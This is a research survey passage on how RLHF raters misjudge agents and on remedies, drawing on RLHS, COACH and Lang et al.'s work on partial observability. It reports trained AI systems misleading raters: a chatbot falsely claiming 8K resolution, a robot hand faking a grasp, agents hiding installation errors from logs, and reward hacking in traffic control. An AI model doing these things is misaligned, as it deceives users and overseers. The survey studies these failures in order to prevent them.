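Raters can sometimes judge more fairly after they know the consequences. Suppose a customer asks a shopping chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot has the product details. If the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and what the chatbot said has shaped that expectation. A chatbot trained on such ratings can learn to raise false hopes.

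In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on immediate ratings. It said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. As training went on, customers became more satisfied but made worse choices.

Their remedy is to use software to predict what the customer will do and what will follow, and to show this to the rater before they give feedback. The simulation of the consequences can leave out what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by exaggerating. This holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because its mistakes don't depend on the chatbot's claims.

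In training, a language model played the customer and supplied the feedback. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half of the people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with simulated consequences. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then found out whether it met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating. The benefit score in the table is −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

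| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Return rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they did not show that one chatbot was misleading people. Liang and colleagues call the return rate "regret", meaning the customer's regret about a purchase, which is different from the measure Knox and colleagues use.

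These results fit Baron and Hershey's rule that an outcome is good evidence when the person who made the decision knew something the judge did not. The chatbot knew whether the television had 8K resolution, and the customer learned this from the consequences. Luck played little part, since the resolution was a fixed fact. A harder test would use advice that is sound but risky, such as a sensible investment that happens to lose money. A single simulated outcome could then mislead a rater just as a real one does. Showing raters many simulated outcomes of the same advice would reduce the problem, because their average approaches the expected result, which is what regret depends on.

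### Teaching raters to judge decisions

Knox and colleagues looked for a formula that fits the way people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried three methods of getting people to judge in line with a given formula. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training on people's judgements.

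In their first experiment, which used the delivery game, 39 people saw each segment's partial return on the screen, described as its score. Another 43 saw each segment's regret, described as an opportunity cost, along with the two totals used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw neither measure. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but raters' answers moved strongly towards whichever measure they saw. The method is only a proof of concept, because calculating these numbers requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

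The second method trained raters in groups of ten. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", and another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the best total still available. They saw a worked example, practised on pairs with feedback, and were told how not to judge. The first group, for example, learned not to choose a path because the van looked likely to score more later. Each person then compared 50 pairs without numbers or feedback.

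The third method changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

The table shows how often people's answers matched each measure, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers had tried to influence.

| Method | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
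|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, people's answers matched regret more often than partial return. This supports Knox and colleagues' claim about how people judge, but it also left less room for the regret methods to make a difference. The match with regret was much higher in the later control groups than in the first, possibly because the two segments in each later pair began in the same place, while those in the first experiment's main set of pairs did not. When both segments start in the same place, the value of the start cancels out, and the rater only has to compare what happened and where each segment ended. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers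 also changed other things between the experiments, including the recruitment website and the wording of the question. Still, a developer who can replay an agent from the same starting point could give raters an easier comparison with little extra work.

After the same training as before, people learned the rules of a new game about a spaceship and compared paths in it. Training in partial return carried over to this game, but training in regret made no difference. This failure is the most important result for practical use, since developers will usually have to train raters on one task and employ them on another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired. Those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate (2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.2) and felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned (4.6 compared with 6.0). Yet they agreed with their rule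 more often (6.6 compared with 4.8). The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, which people already seem to do to some extent.

Better agreement with a formula did not always produce a better agent. The ten people who learned to judge by partial return followed it closely, but reward functions learned from their answers often led to poor behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem with unlimited comparisons described above, because the data contained too few pairs in which one segment finished early. Adding 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels improved the results. In the spaceship game, training in regret didn't change how well people's answers fitted the regret formula, but the reward functions learned from those answers were nearly optimal more often than the control group's. With ten people in each group,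 this difference could be chance.

Changing the question had a small but statistically significant effect for partial return and no significant effect for regret. The question "Which path do you prefer?" may already lead people to think about the quality of the decisions. These figures describe only raters who understood the game. In the experiment on wording, the researchers excluded data from 33 of the 60 participants because they failed comprehension or attention checks.

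All of these tests used games without chance, in which judging the decision and judging the change in the agent's prospects give the same answer. The answers can differ when chance is involved, so the researchers ran another experiment with tunnels that sent the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the goal and a bad one close to it, wherever the van came out. A second measure, the change in expected return, adds the rewards in the segment to the value of the end state and subtracts the value of the start state, so the van scores higher if it happens to come out of a well-placed tunnel.

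The researchers asked ten people which path reflected better decision-making. Their answers matched regret 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% in the control group. To draw attention to where the van ended up, the researchers asked another ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" These answers matched the change in expected return 69.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% in the control group. Neither difference was significant, but by a different statistical measure, the second question unintentionally moved people towards regret.

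The control group matched the two measures almost equally often, so the experiment doesn't settle whether people judge decisions or results when luck plays a part. Asking people directly about decision-making did not make them ignore luck, and Baron and Hershey's findings suggest that it would be hard to get them to do so with a single line of instructions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that training raters to follow a rule does not tell them what to want, because it leaves their goals unchanged and affects only how they turn those goals into a choice between two segments. They also cite earlier studies in which people changed their judgements because they believed they were training an AI system, so an ordinary question may not reveal uninfluenced preferences either.

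The experiments can't fully test this reply, because the researchers set the goals by telling participants what each coin and collision was worth. A rule might prevent a rater with personal views about safe driving from applying those views. Some rules seem to impose more on raters than others. In the training experiment, people's agreement with their rule averaged 6.3 out of 7 for regret but 4.2 for partial return, so the partial return group often gave answers they did not agree with.

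A related worry is that the training merely taught people more about the game's rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that all the raters in their analysis had passed a test on the game. If one group had understood the rewards better, its answers should also have fitted both formulas better than the other groups' answers did. In the original game, however, each group's answers best fitted the formula that the researchers had aimed for with that group.

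### Comparing whole attempts

Another solution is to show raters complete attempts, which removes the gap between the two measures. If two attempts begin in the same situation and both run to the end of the task, their starting values are equal and no reward follows the end. If the task also involves no chance, the attempt with the higher partial return always has the lower regret. In the coin example, the van that went for the coins would need eight more moves to reach the goal, for a total of −11 + 2 + 50 = 41. The direct path totals 45. The difference of 4 equals the difference in regret between the two short segments.

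Most language model training compares complete answers to a single prompt. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this largely removes the difference between the formulas. The difference returns when a model acts over many steps and raters see only some of them.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, chose whole attempts for this reason. Their method starts with a human-written reward function and uses comparisons to correct its faults. In one simulation, the faulty function rewarded a high average speed, so the agent learned to make self-driving cars block a slip road to keep motorway traffic moving quickly. A short clip of the motorway would look like a success, but a complete run would also include the drivers who never got on to it.

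A program, rather than people, made the comparisons in this study. The researchers could not easily make it judge segments by regret, because calculating the best possible choices in such complicated tasks takes too much computing. They also did not want it to judge segments by partial return, since Knox and colleagues had found that people do not judge that way. For whole attempts, the program could simply add up the rewards.

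Faults are hard to find in the long record of a whole attempt, and the researchers suspect this made their results noisier. Judging whole attempts would also be a heavy burden on human raters, since an attempt lasted 300 steps in the traffic task and 5,760 in a task of controlling a patient's insulin. Showing whole attempts also doesn't remove the effect of luck. A complete record of a gambler's evening still ends with a win or a loss, and the rater has to know the odds to tell whether the bets were wise.

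## The case for telling raters what the agent can do

In many tasks, an action's chance of success depends on the agent's skill. A self-driving car might take a quick road beside a cliff or a slower one away from the edge. The cliff road is better if the car steers well and worse if it tends to drift. Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use cases like this to argue that raters need to know what the agent can do.

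Suppose a risky move earns 1 point if the agent acts correctly on the next step and loses 1 point if it doesn't, while a safe move earns nothing. If the agent acts correctly 90% of the time, the risky move is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average. At 40%, it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The two moves are equally good at 50%, so the rater only needs to know whether the agent acts correctly more or less than half the time.

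A longer clip would not show raters whether the agent is reliable. An agent that is right 40% of the time will still produce some successful clips, and those will look just like clips from a reliable agent.

### Putting the rater's beliefs into the formula

The regret formula assumes that the agent will make the best possible choices after each action, which leaves no room for clumsiness. Dandekar and colleagues replace that assumption with whatever the rater expects of the agent. Each step in a segment gets this score:

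score of a step = value of the action taken − value of the situation

Both values assume that the agent behaves as the rater believes it will. The scores are added up over the segment, and the difference between the two totals goes into the usual logistic formula. Two raters who want the same thing from the agent can therefore choose differently. One who thinks the agent is 90% reliable will choose the risky move over the safe one with probability logistic(0.8), or about 0.69, while one who thinks it is 40% reliable will do so with probability 0.45.

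The belief that matters for training is what raters think the agent will be able to do afterwards. If the agent can learn to act perfectly, and the raters can give unlimited answers without error, they should judge it as if it already acted perfectly. But unreliable motors, or a learning method too simple to represent the best policy, may permanently limit the agent. In that case, Dandekar and colleagues say, raters should judge by the best policy the agent can reach.

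They also prove a limit on the harm from a mistaken belief. Let δ be the value lost when the belief leads the rater to favour a worse action in some situation. Then:

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

The proof starts from a standard result that the gap between two policies is the average shortfall of the worse one's choices, weighted by how often it meets each situation, times 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the policies differ in only one situation, with a shortfall of δ, the gap is δ / (1 − γ) times the share of the agent's time spent there. That share can't exceed 1, so the gap is at most δ / (1 − γ). With several mistaken beliefs, the same limit holds using the largest δ, because the shares still add up to no more than 1.

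A rater who believes the 40% agent is 90% reliable will favour a move that loses 0.2 points, so δ is 0.2. If γ is 0.9, the agent can lose at most 2 points in total. If it faces that choice only 5% of the time, it loses 0.1 points. The limit is much higher in long tasks, reaching 20 points when γ is 0.99.

The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and always answer correctly given what they believe. It also assumes a tabular policy, which stores a separate choice for every situation. A neural network doesn't store its choices separately, so a rater's wrong answer about one cliff edge could change how the car drives near others.

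### When the simulated rater misjudges the agent

Dandekar and colleagues tested less tidy conditions by simulating an agent on a grid of 49 squares. The agent lost 1 point for most moves, gained 200 for reaching the goal, and lost 200 for entering either of two cliff squares. Its noise level was fixed. At 0.3, for example, it made a random move 30% of the time, however well it was trained. A program acted as the rater and judged trajectories using an assumed noise level, which could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

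| Rater's belief about noise | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A rater with a correct belief about the agent's noise produced the best result at three of the four noise levels. When the agent was clumsier than the rater thought, it learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off. At a noise of 0.1, however, a rater who believed the agent was perfect produced a return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for a rater who had the noise right.

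A more accurate belief did not always give a better result, either. For the noisiest agent, a belief of 0.1 did worse than a belief of 0, even though it was closer to the truth. A perfect agent lost at least 4.4 points when it was underrated, more than any overrated agent lost. Telling raters to expect a few slips could therefore backfire if the agent makes almost none. The experiment used one small grid and no human raters, so these details may not carry over to other tasks, but they are a reason not to assume that giving raters a more accurate picture of the agent will always improve it.

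### Beliefs about a self-driving car

The same researchers then tested whether beliefs about ability affect people's choices. They recruited 259 people online and divided them at random into three groups. The first group watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. The second watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no introductory video. The researchers asked people in the first two groups to write down what skills the car still needed to learn, and the answers showed that those who had watched the crashes thought less of its driving.

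Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and both cars in a pair followed the same route for the same length of time. One car drove faster, and a small mistake could have made it collide or break a traffic law. The other drove more cautiously. The instructions said the answers would be used to improve a self-driving car.

The researchers kept only the 146 people who strongly preferred, with extreme confidence, normal driving to both crashing and running a red light. They then dropped eight at random to make equal groups of 46, and analysed only the answers people gave with extremely high confidence.

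People who had seen the bad driving favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, a measure of how far two groups differ, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call a small effect. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the bad driving is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the bad driving and 0.847 for the good).

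Beliefs about the agent therefore shift people's choices, at least when those beliefs differ greatly. But the study had no correct answers to compare the choices with, so it doesn't show whether either group judged more accurately. The videos gave people opposite impressions of the car, and the study didn't test whether an accurate one would have helped. It also kept only very confident answers, which excluded cases where people were torn between speed and caution, and where a belief about the car may matter most.

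Informing raters is still a reasonable thing to try. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling them about limits that a clip would not show, such as an unusually wide turning circle, along with the agent's expected strengths and weaknesses. They warn that this helps only if raters can understand the information, which may take technical knowledge.

### Marking an agent against its own record

Raters also form an impression of the agent by watching it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

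Each participant watched the dog make three scripted runs. In the first two, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third, every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step and only the dog's record differed.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Average feedback on the step | Median |
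|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had been bad tended to reward the step, while everyone else tended to punish it. The "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as an agent learns, but those trainers might have been getting tired. Tiredness is a poor explanation here because everyone had already sat through two runs.

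A teacher can praise a struggling pupil for a mediocre essay and criticise a stronger pupil for the same work without being inconsistent, as long as everyone understands the feedback as a comment on progress. The feedback becomes misleading when software treats it as a fixed score for the essay. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed a learning method, COACH, that interprets feedback as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

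Suppose three actions are worth 1, 5 and 10 points. The middle action is an improvement of 4 for an agent that always takes the worst one, but a drop of 5 for an agent that always takes the best one. Once an agent has settled on the middle action, repeating it scores 0, which matches the way trainers' praise fades. The researchers used COACH to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot.

Comparisons avoid part of this problem. When both options start in the same situation, the value of that situation cancels out, as it does with regret, so the dog's record should matter much less when people compare two routes than when they score one. But with the cliff road, the rater still has to predict how well the agent will steer after choosing it. A developer who uses comparisons can probably worry less about raters grading on a curve, but must still consider what they expect the agent to do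 next.

### Letting the questions show what the agent knows

A robot's questions can mislead a rater about what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm learning to put away dishes. It has learned to stack them but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question might ask the rater to choose between a low path that stacks the dishes and a high path that leaves them unstacked. The answer would tell the robot how high to carry the dishes, but the rater would wrongly conclude that it was still unsure about stacking them.

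The software scores each possible question on how much the robot should learn from the answer and how well the question shows the person what the robot has learned so far. A good question about the dishes would show two paths at different heights that both end in a neat stack. As the robot learns more, it gains less from each answer, so the software gradually shifts towards questions chosen to keep the person informed.

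In an online study, 50 people correctly worked out which preferences a robot had learned and which it was unsure of from videos of its questions alone. Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks in a laboratory, with eight questions per task. The new questions were easier to answer and revealed more about the robot than questions chosen only to gain information. People saw no significant difference between the two kinds of question in how well the robot had learned what they wanted.

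Another ten people could stop the dish-stacking lessons whenever they thought the robot was ready to work alone, up to a limit of twelve questions. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People never felt sure enough to stop with the purely informative questions and answered all twelve, but they stopped after about six with the new ones. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. The same ten people taught it with both kinds of question, and they noticed that it hadn't learned this only when they used the new ones.

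Habibian and colleagues tested only ten people, and measured whether they understood the robot, not whether they compared its movements more accurately. But the method informs raters without giving them anything extra to watch, because they learn about the agent from clips they would have had to watch anyway. It would be harder to apply to an agent with hundreds of things to learn. These robots had only two or three preferences to reveal at a time, and the researchers expect that showing everything at once will stop working as the number grows.

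### What people do when they know they are training an AI

Raters have beliefs about their own role as well as about the agent. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, and one randomly chosen round counted towards a small bonus.

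In the first experiment, the researchers told about half of the 217 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These people rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others, giving up some of their own bonus. They might have done this to get better offers from the AI later. To test that possibility, the researchers ran a second experiment with 339 people and told one group that only other people would face the AI. That group also rejected more unfair offers than people who heard nothing about training, and about as many as those who expected to meet the AI themselves.

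Nobody had told these participants how the AI would learn from their choices, so they had to guess what it would learn from a rejection. A rater judging clips may likewise choose the answer that seems most instructive instead of the behaviour they prefer. Because of findings like these, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare raters' answers to survey responses.

Raters may not work out what each answer will teach the agent. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), the same team had people train an AI that would later respond to proposals. Accepting low offers would have paid them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. People rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than on calculation. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a Washington University in St. Louis news report on the research,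 Kool similarly says that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

People can also keep this habit after the training ends. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) describes five experiments in which people played again after learning that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often. If the same happens when people rate clips, someone who moves from training an agent to checking its finished work may keep trying to teach it, even though the job is now to report whether it succeeded.

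However, giving raters information may not change their judgements if they don't read it. In the first of two experiments in *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let people choose whether to read about how their data would train an AI. Most agreed to the training without reading the explanation, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers, but they had chosen to read it and may have cared more about fairness to begin with. In the second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one. A developer who adds a page about the agent's limits to the instructions should probably check that raters have read it, or use a short video that they can't skip.

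### When the agent outgrows its labels

The main objection to judging an agent by its ability is that the ability changes. A rater who knows that the agent in the earlier sum is 40% reliable will rightly choose the safe move. If training then raises its reliability to 90%, the old answer stays in the database, and the agent loses 0.8 points every time it follows that answer. That is four times the loss from the opposite mistake, in which a rater overrates the 40% agent. Following the old answer could also keep the agent unreliable, since an agent that learns to avoid the risky move gets no practice at what comes after it.

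The virtual dog shows how such answers could conflict. A trainer who praises the detour in the first week and punishes it in the third still wants the dog to go to the same place. But software that pools all the feedback as if it had been given at one time will label the same step both good and bad.

Dandekar and colleagues propose collecting comparisons in rounds between periods of training, and showing raters clips of the agent's latest behaviour before each round. Raters would then see what the agent can do now, and perhaps also how their earlier answers had changed it. Showing the clips takes up rating time, and the developer would still have to discard the old answers, give them less weight or ask the questions again. COACH avoids the problem of old answers by applying feedback to the current policy almost at once instead of storing it for later training. However, somebody has to watch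 the agent as it learns, and nobody can reuse the feedback to train another agent.

Regular updates also don't quite give raters the belief the theory calls for, which is about what the agent will be able to do when training ends. A clip of the latest version shows only what it can do now. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that final ability is hard to predict. If raters see a car weaving between lanes in the first round, they may teach it to avoid the manoeuvres it would have mastered by the tenth.

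Lasting limits are the safest thing to tell raters about. A car with a wide turning circle will still have one after training, so an answer that allows for it will not go out of date. But the car's lane-keeping may improve within days, so a developer who tells raters about it should record which version of the car they judged. Checking finished work is easier because the agent has already acted with the ability it had at the time.

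## The case for showing raters what is hidden from them

A rater can know an agent's abilities perfectly and still misjudge it if something important happened out of view. Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early OpenAI experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but on video it seemed to be holding the ball. The raters approved, so training rewarded the agent for appearing to grasp the ball.

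Christiano and colleagues avoided a similar problem by removing the penalty on torque, which raters could not see, from the agent's goal. This was reasonable in a simulation, where straining a joint does no damage. But a developer training a real robot may care about wear on its motors, and raters who see only video will not mark the robot down for it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) made a general argument from such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If people judge only what they can see, training rewards whatever looks best to them, which may not be the best behaviour. They expect the problem to grow as language models do more of their work in the background. A ChatGPT user, for example, may rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model based it on. They hope their results will encourage developers to let raters observe everything that happened. Where this is impossible,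 they suggest that the training software should account for what raters could not see.

### How a hidden event affects a comparison

Suppose an agent installs software for a user, and the rater reads only a log file. The agent can keep error messages out of the log. A successful installation is worth 5 points and a failed one −5.

The model that Lang and colleagues use has four steps. Something happens, such as a failed installation whose error message the agent has suppressed. The rater then sees part of it, in this case a clean log that would look the same after a success. From the log, the rater forms a belief, which gives a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. Finally, the rater compares this log with another by the return they expect under that belief. A trusting rater who thinks that a clean log means success 80% of the time gives it this score:

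0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3

If the other log shows an error, the rater knows that the installation failed and scores it −5, which is 8 below the clean log. Under the usual logistic formula, a difference of 8 means the rater will almost always choose the clean log, even when both installations failed.

Ordinary training software does not model the rater's beliefs about what is hidden. It fits the reward model as if the rater had seen everything, so a hidden failure gets the same score of 3 as a quiet success. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, training then favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, meaning the return the rater would expect after seeing only the visible part. Their proof covers cases where the same events always produce the same view.

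The rater in this model is better at probability than most people, since they average over everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### Hiding failures and proving successes

A rater with a partial view can make two kinds of error:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent return − true return)

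underestimation error = max(0, true return − apparent return)

Here max(0, x) means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The trusting rater overestimates a hidden failure by 3 − (−5) = 8 and underestimates a quiet success by 5 − 3 = 2.

To see how these errors affect training, suppose the agent could learn either of two methods. The careful method succeeds 90% of the time and leaves any error messages in the log. The careless method succeeds 50% of the time and removes them.

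| Average per attempt | Careful, errors visible | Careless, errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 4 | 0 |
| Apparent return | 2.2 | 3 |
| Overestimation error | 0 | 4 |
| Underestimation error | 1.8 | 1 |

Training on this rater's answers favours the careless method, although that method is worth 4 points less. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher than a reference policy's. A policy that systematically produces false beliefs and scores better because of them meets the definition, whether or not it intends to deceive.

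Making the rater more suspicious creates a different problem. A wary rater who thinks a clean log means success only 10% of the time scores it 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4, which underrates an honest agent's quiet success by 9 points. Suppose the agent can write a long log that proves each step worked. The user finds long logs a nuisance, so a success reported this way is worth only 4, but the rater can see that it is a success and scores it 4. Writing the long log therefore raises the agent's score by 8 points and leaves the user 1 point worse off.

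Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. In their analogy, a PhD student meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time discussing what to do next. If the student describes the work for the full hour, the adviser is better informed but the student gets no advice.

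Both raters still reward the agent for hiding failures. Even the wary one gives a hidden failure −4 and an open failure −5. The trusting rater also encourages long logs, because it gives a proven success 4 and a quiet one only 3. If the agent can choose its log after seeing the result, it does best with this rater by proving its successes and hiding its failures. Lang and colleagues found the same pattern in a mathematical example where the agent had no control over the result. The policy that looked best hid bad luck and gave up some reward to reveal good luck.

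### Why one of the two faults must appear

The main theorem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* compares a truly best policy that does not have the highest apparent return with a policy that has the highest apparent return but is not truly the best. If the same events always look the same to raters, the policy with the highest apparent return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best policy.

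The reason follows from the definitions of the two errors:

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

All four quantities are averages for a policy. The policy that looks best has the higher apparent return but the lower true return, so the errors must account for the difference. Either its overestimation error is higher or its underestimation error is lower. A higher overestimation error combined with a higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error combined with a lower true return is called overjustification.

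Training with a partial view can still succeed, even if the rater misjudges individual attempts, when the policy that looks best to the rater is also the best. In that case the theorem's conditions aren't met. When they are met, the theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be.

The definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests. In the table above, the careless method has a lower underestimation error than the careful one only because it produces fewer successes to underrate. It therefore counts as overjustification, although the agent hasn't justified anything. Similarly, in one of Lang and colleagues' experiments, an agent that skipped part of its task met both definitions.

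A rater who knew the agent's policy could avoid these problems. If the rater knows that the careless method fails half the time and hides its errors, they give a clean log from that method 0, which is the method's true average. They give a clean log from the careful method 5, because it always means success, and they give that method's open failures −5, so the method averages the correct 4. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, an ideal reasoner who knows the policy and how the environment works gives scores that are right on average. Such a rater wouldn't need to watch anything, because they could calculate the expected return directly.

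The rater would still be wrong about individual attempts, since every hidden failure would score 0 instead of −5. Lang and colleagues also call this case unrealistic. The rater would need to know both roughly how capable the agent is and how often it hides its failures, which can change throughout training.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

The training software might do better if it were given the rater's beliefs. The trusting rater's comparisons show a gap of 8 points between a clean log and an open failure. If the software's input includes the rater's belief that a clean log has only an 80% chance of meaning success, it can calculate the true difference between success and failure as 8 / 0.8 = 10 points. Without that input, it would put the difference at 8 points.

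This calculation assumes that a hidden failure is exactly as bad as an open one. If that isn't certain, the clean log's score of 3 is an average of two unknown values. Success could be worth 5 and a hidden failure −5, or success could be worth 2.5 and a hidden failure 5, since 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5 is also 3. An agent trained on the second pair of values would learn to fail and hide it, and comparing more clean logs would never rule that pair out.

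Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons and complete knowledge of the rater's beliefs, the software can recover the true return only in this form:

recovered return = true return + constant + ambiguity

The constant is harmless because it raises or lowers every trajectory's return equally. The ambiguity is any change to the returns that can be produced by altering the rewards for individual situations and that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. In the example, lowering the value of success by 2.5 and raising the value of a hidden failure by 10 meets the second condition, because 0.8 × (−2.5) + 0.2 × 10 = 0.

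The comparisons are enough when zero is the only change that meets both conditions. This can happen even if two trajectories produce identical logs, because the situations in them may also occur in trajectories that the rater can tell apart. Comparisons of those trajectories determine the missing values.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated tasks in which an agent installed one package and could then try to install a second. In the first task the agent could hide errors, so if the log didn't mention the second package, the rater could not tell whether the agent had skipped it or had failed and hidden the error. In the second task a successful installation left no message unless the agent chose a long log, so a missing message could mean that the agent had installed the package or that it had not tried. A program acted as the rater. The table shows what the agent learned to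 do about the second package.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary training | Training that allowed for beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors | Try, show errors |
| Errors can be hidden, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try, show errors | Stop | Stop |
| Success is silent, 50% | 90% success | Skip | Try, short log | Try, short log |
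| Success is silent, 50% | 10% success | Try, long log | Try, short log | Try, short log |

Ordinary training led to the wrong policy in all four cases, and accounting for the rater's beliefs corrected three of them. In the second row, the rater was so suspicious of silence that the agent attempted an installation that would probably fail, to have something to show. The attempt was worth −2.5 points on average, while stopping was worth 1.

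Lang and colleagues attribute the one remaining mistake to ambiguity. They attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity there too. They also constructed a case in which some return functions that fit the rater's answers lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does, so knowing the rater's beliefs does not guarantee improvement.

The software can usually only estimate those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the estimate cause only small errors in the recovered return. How much an error matters depends on the rater. If the software assumes the trusting rater's 80% is 75%, it calculates a difference of about 10.7 between success and failure instead of 10. With the wary rater, the gap between a clean log and an open failure is only 1 point. If the software assumes that rater's 10% is 5%,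 it calculates a difference of 1 / 0.05 = 20, twice the true value.

### Modelling what the rater noticed

People do not assign a probability to every sequence of events that might have produced a log, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. The rater has a value for each feature and scores behaviour by adding up the values of the features they think it has. In the robot hand example, software given the rater's belief that the hand was holding the ball could credit grasping, rather than the position that only looked like grasping.

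This approach also covers behaviour that the rater can see but doesn't understand. Suppose working code is worth 5 points and a security flaw subtracts 8. A rater who misses the flaw in a working program gives the program 5 points when it should get −3. If the rater never notices any flaws, their scores are equally consistent with flaws subtracting 8 points, subtracting nothing or adding points.

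Now suppose the rater also sees a program with an obvious flaw and scores it −3. Comparing the two scores shows that a flaw lowers the score by 8 points. If the software can identify the flaw the rater missed, it can correct the first score too. Raters therefore don't have to notice every fault, but they must notice each kind that matters in at least some examples. A developer could ensure this by showing raters everything in a few well-chosen cases.

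It is hard to find out what raters missed. Lang and Forré suggest using two versions of a large AI model, one to represent what happened and the other to represent what a typical rater would understand. The second might be instructed to think like a rater, or it might be an earlier, less capable version. The software would learn the value of each feature by fitting the rater's feedback to the second version, then apply those values to the first.

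Lang and Forré did not test this proposal, and they describe the imitation of human beliefs as its most speculative part. A model told to think like a rater may change its answers while its internal workings still represent the flaw that the rater would miss. A simpler use for software that can detect what a rater has missed is to point it out to the rater. Modelling the rater's beliefs is more useful when the rater wouldn't understand the explanation, as with a subtle error in a mathematical proof.

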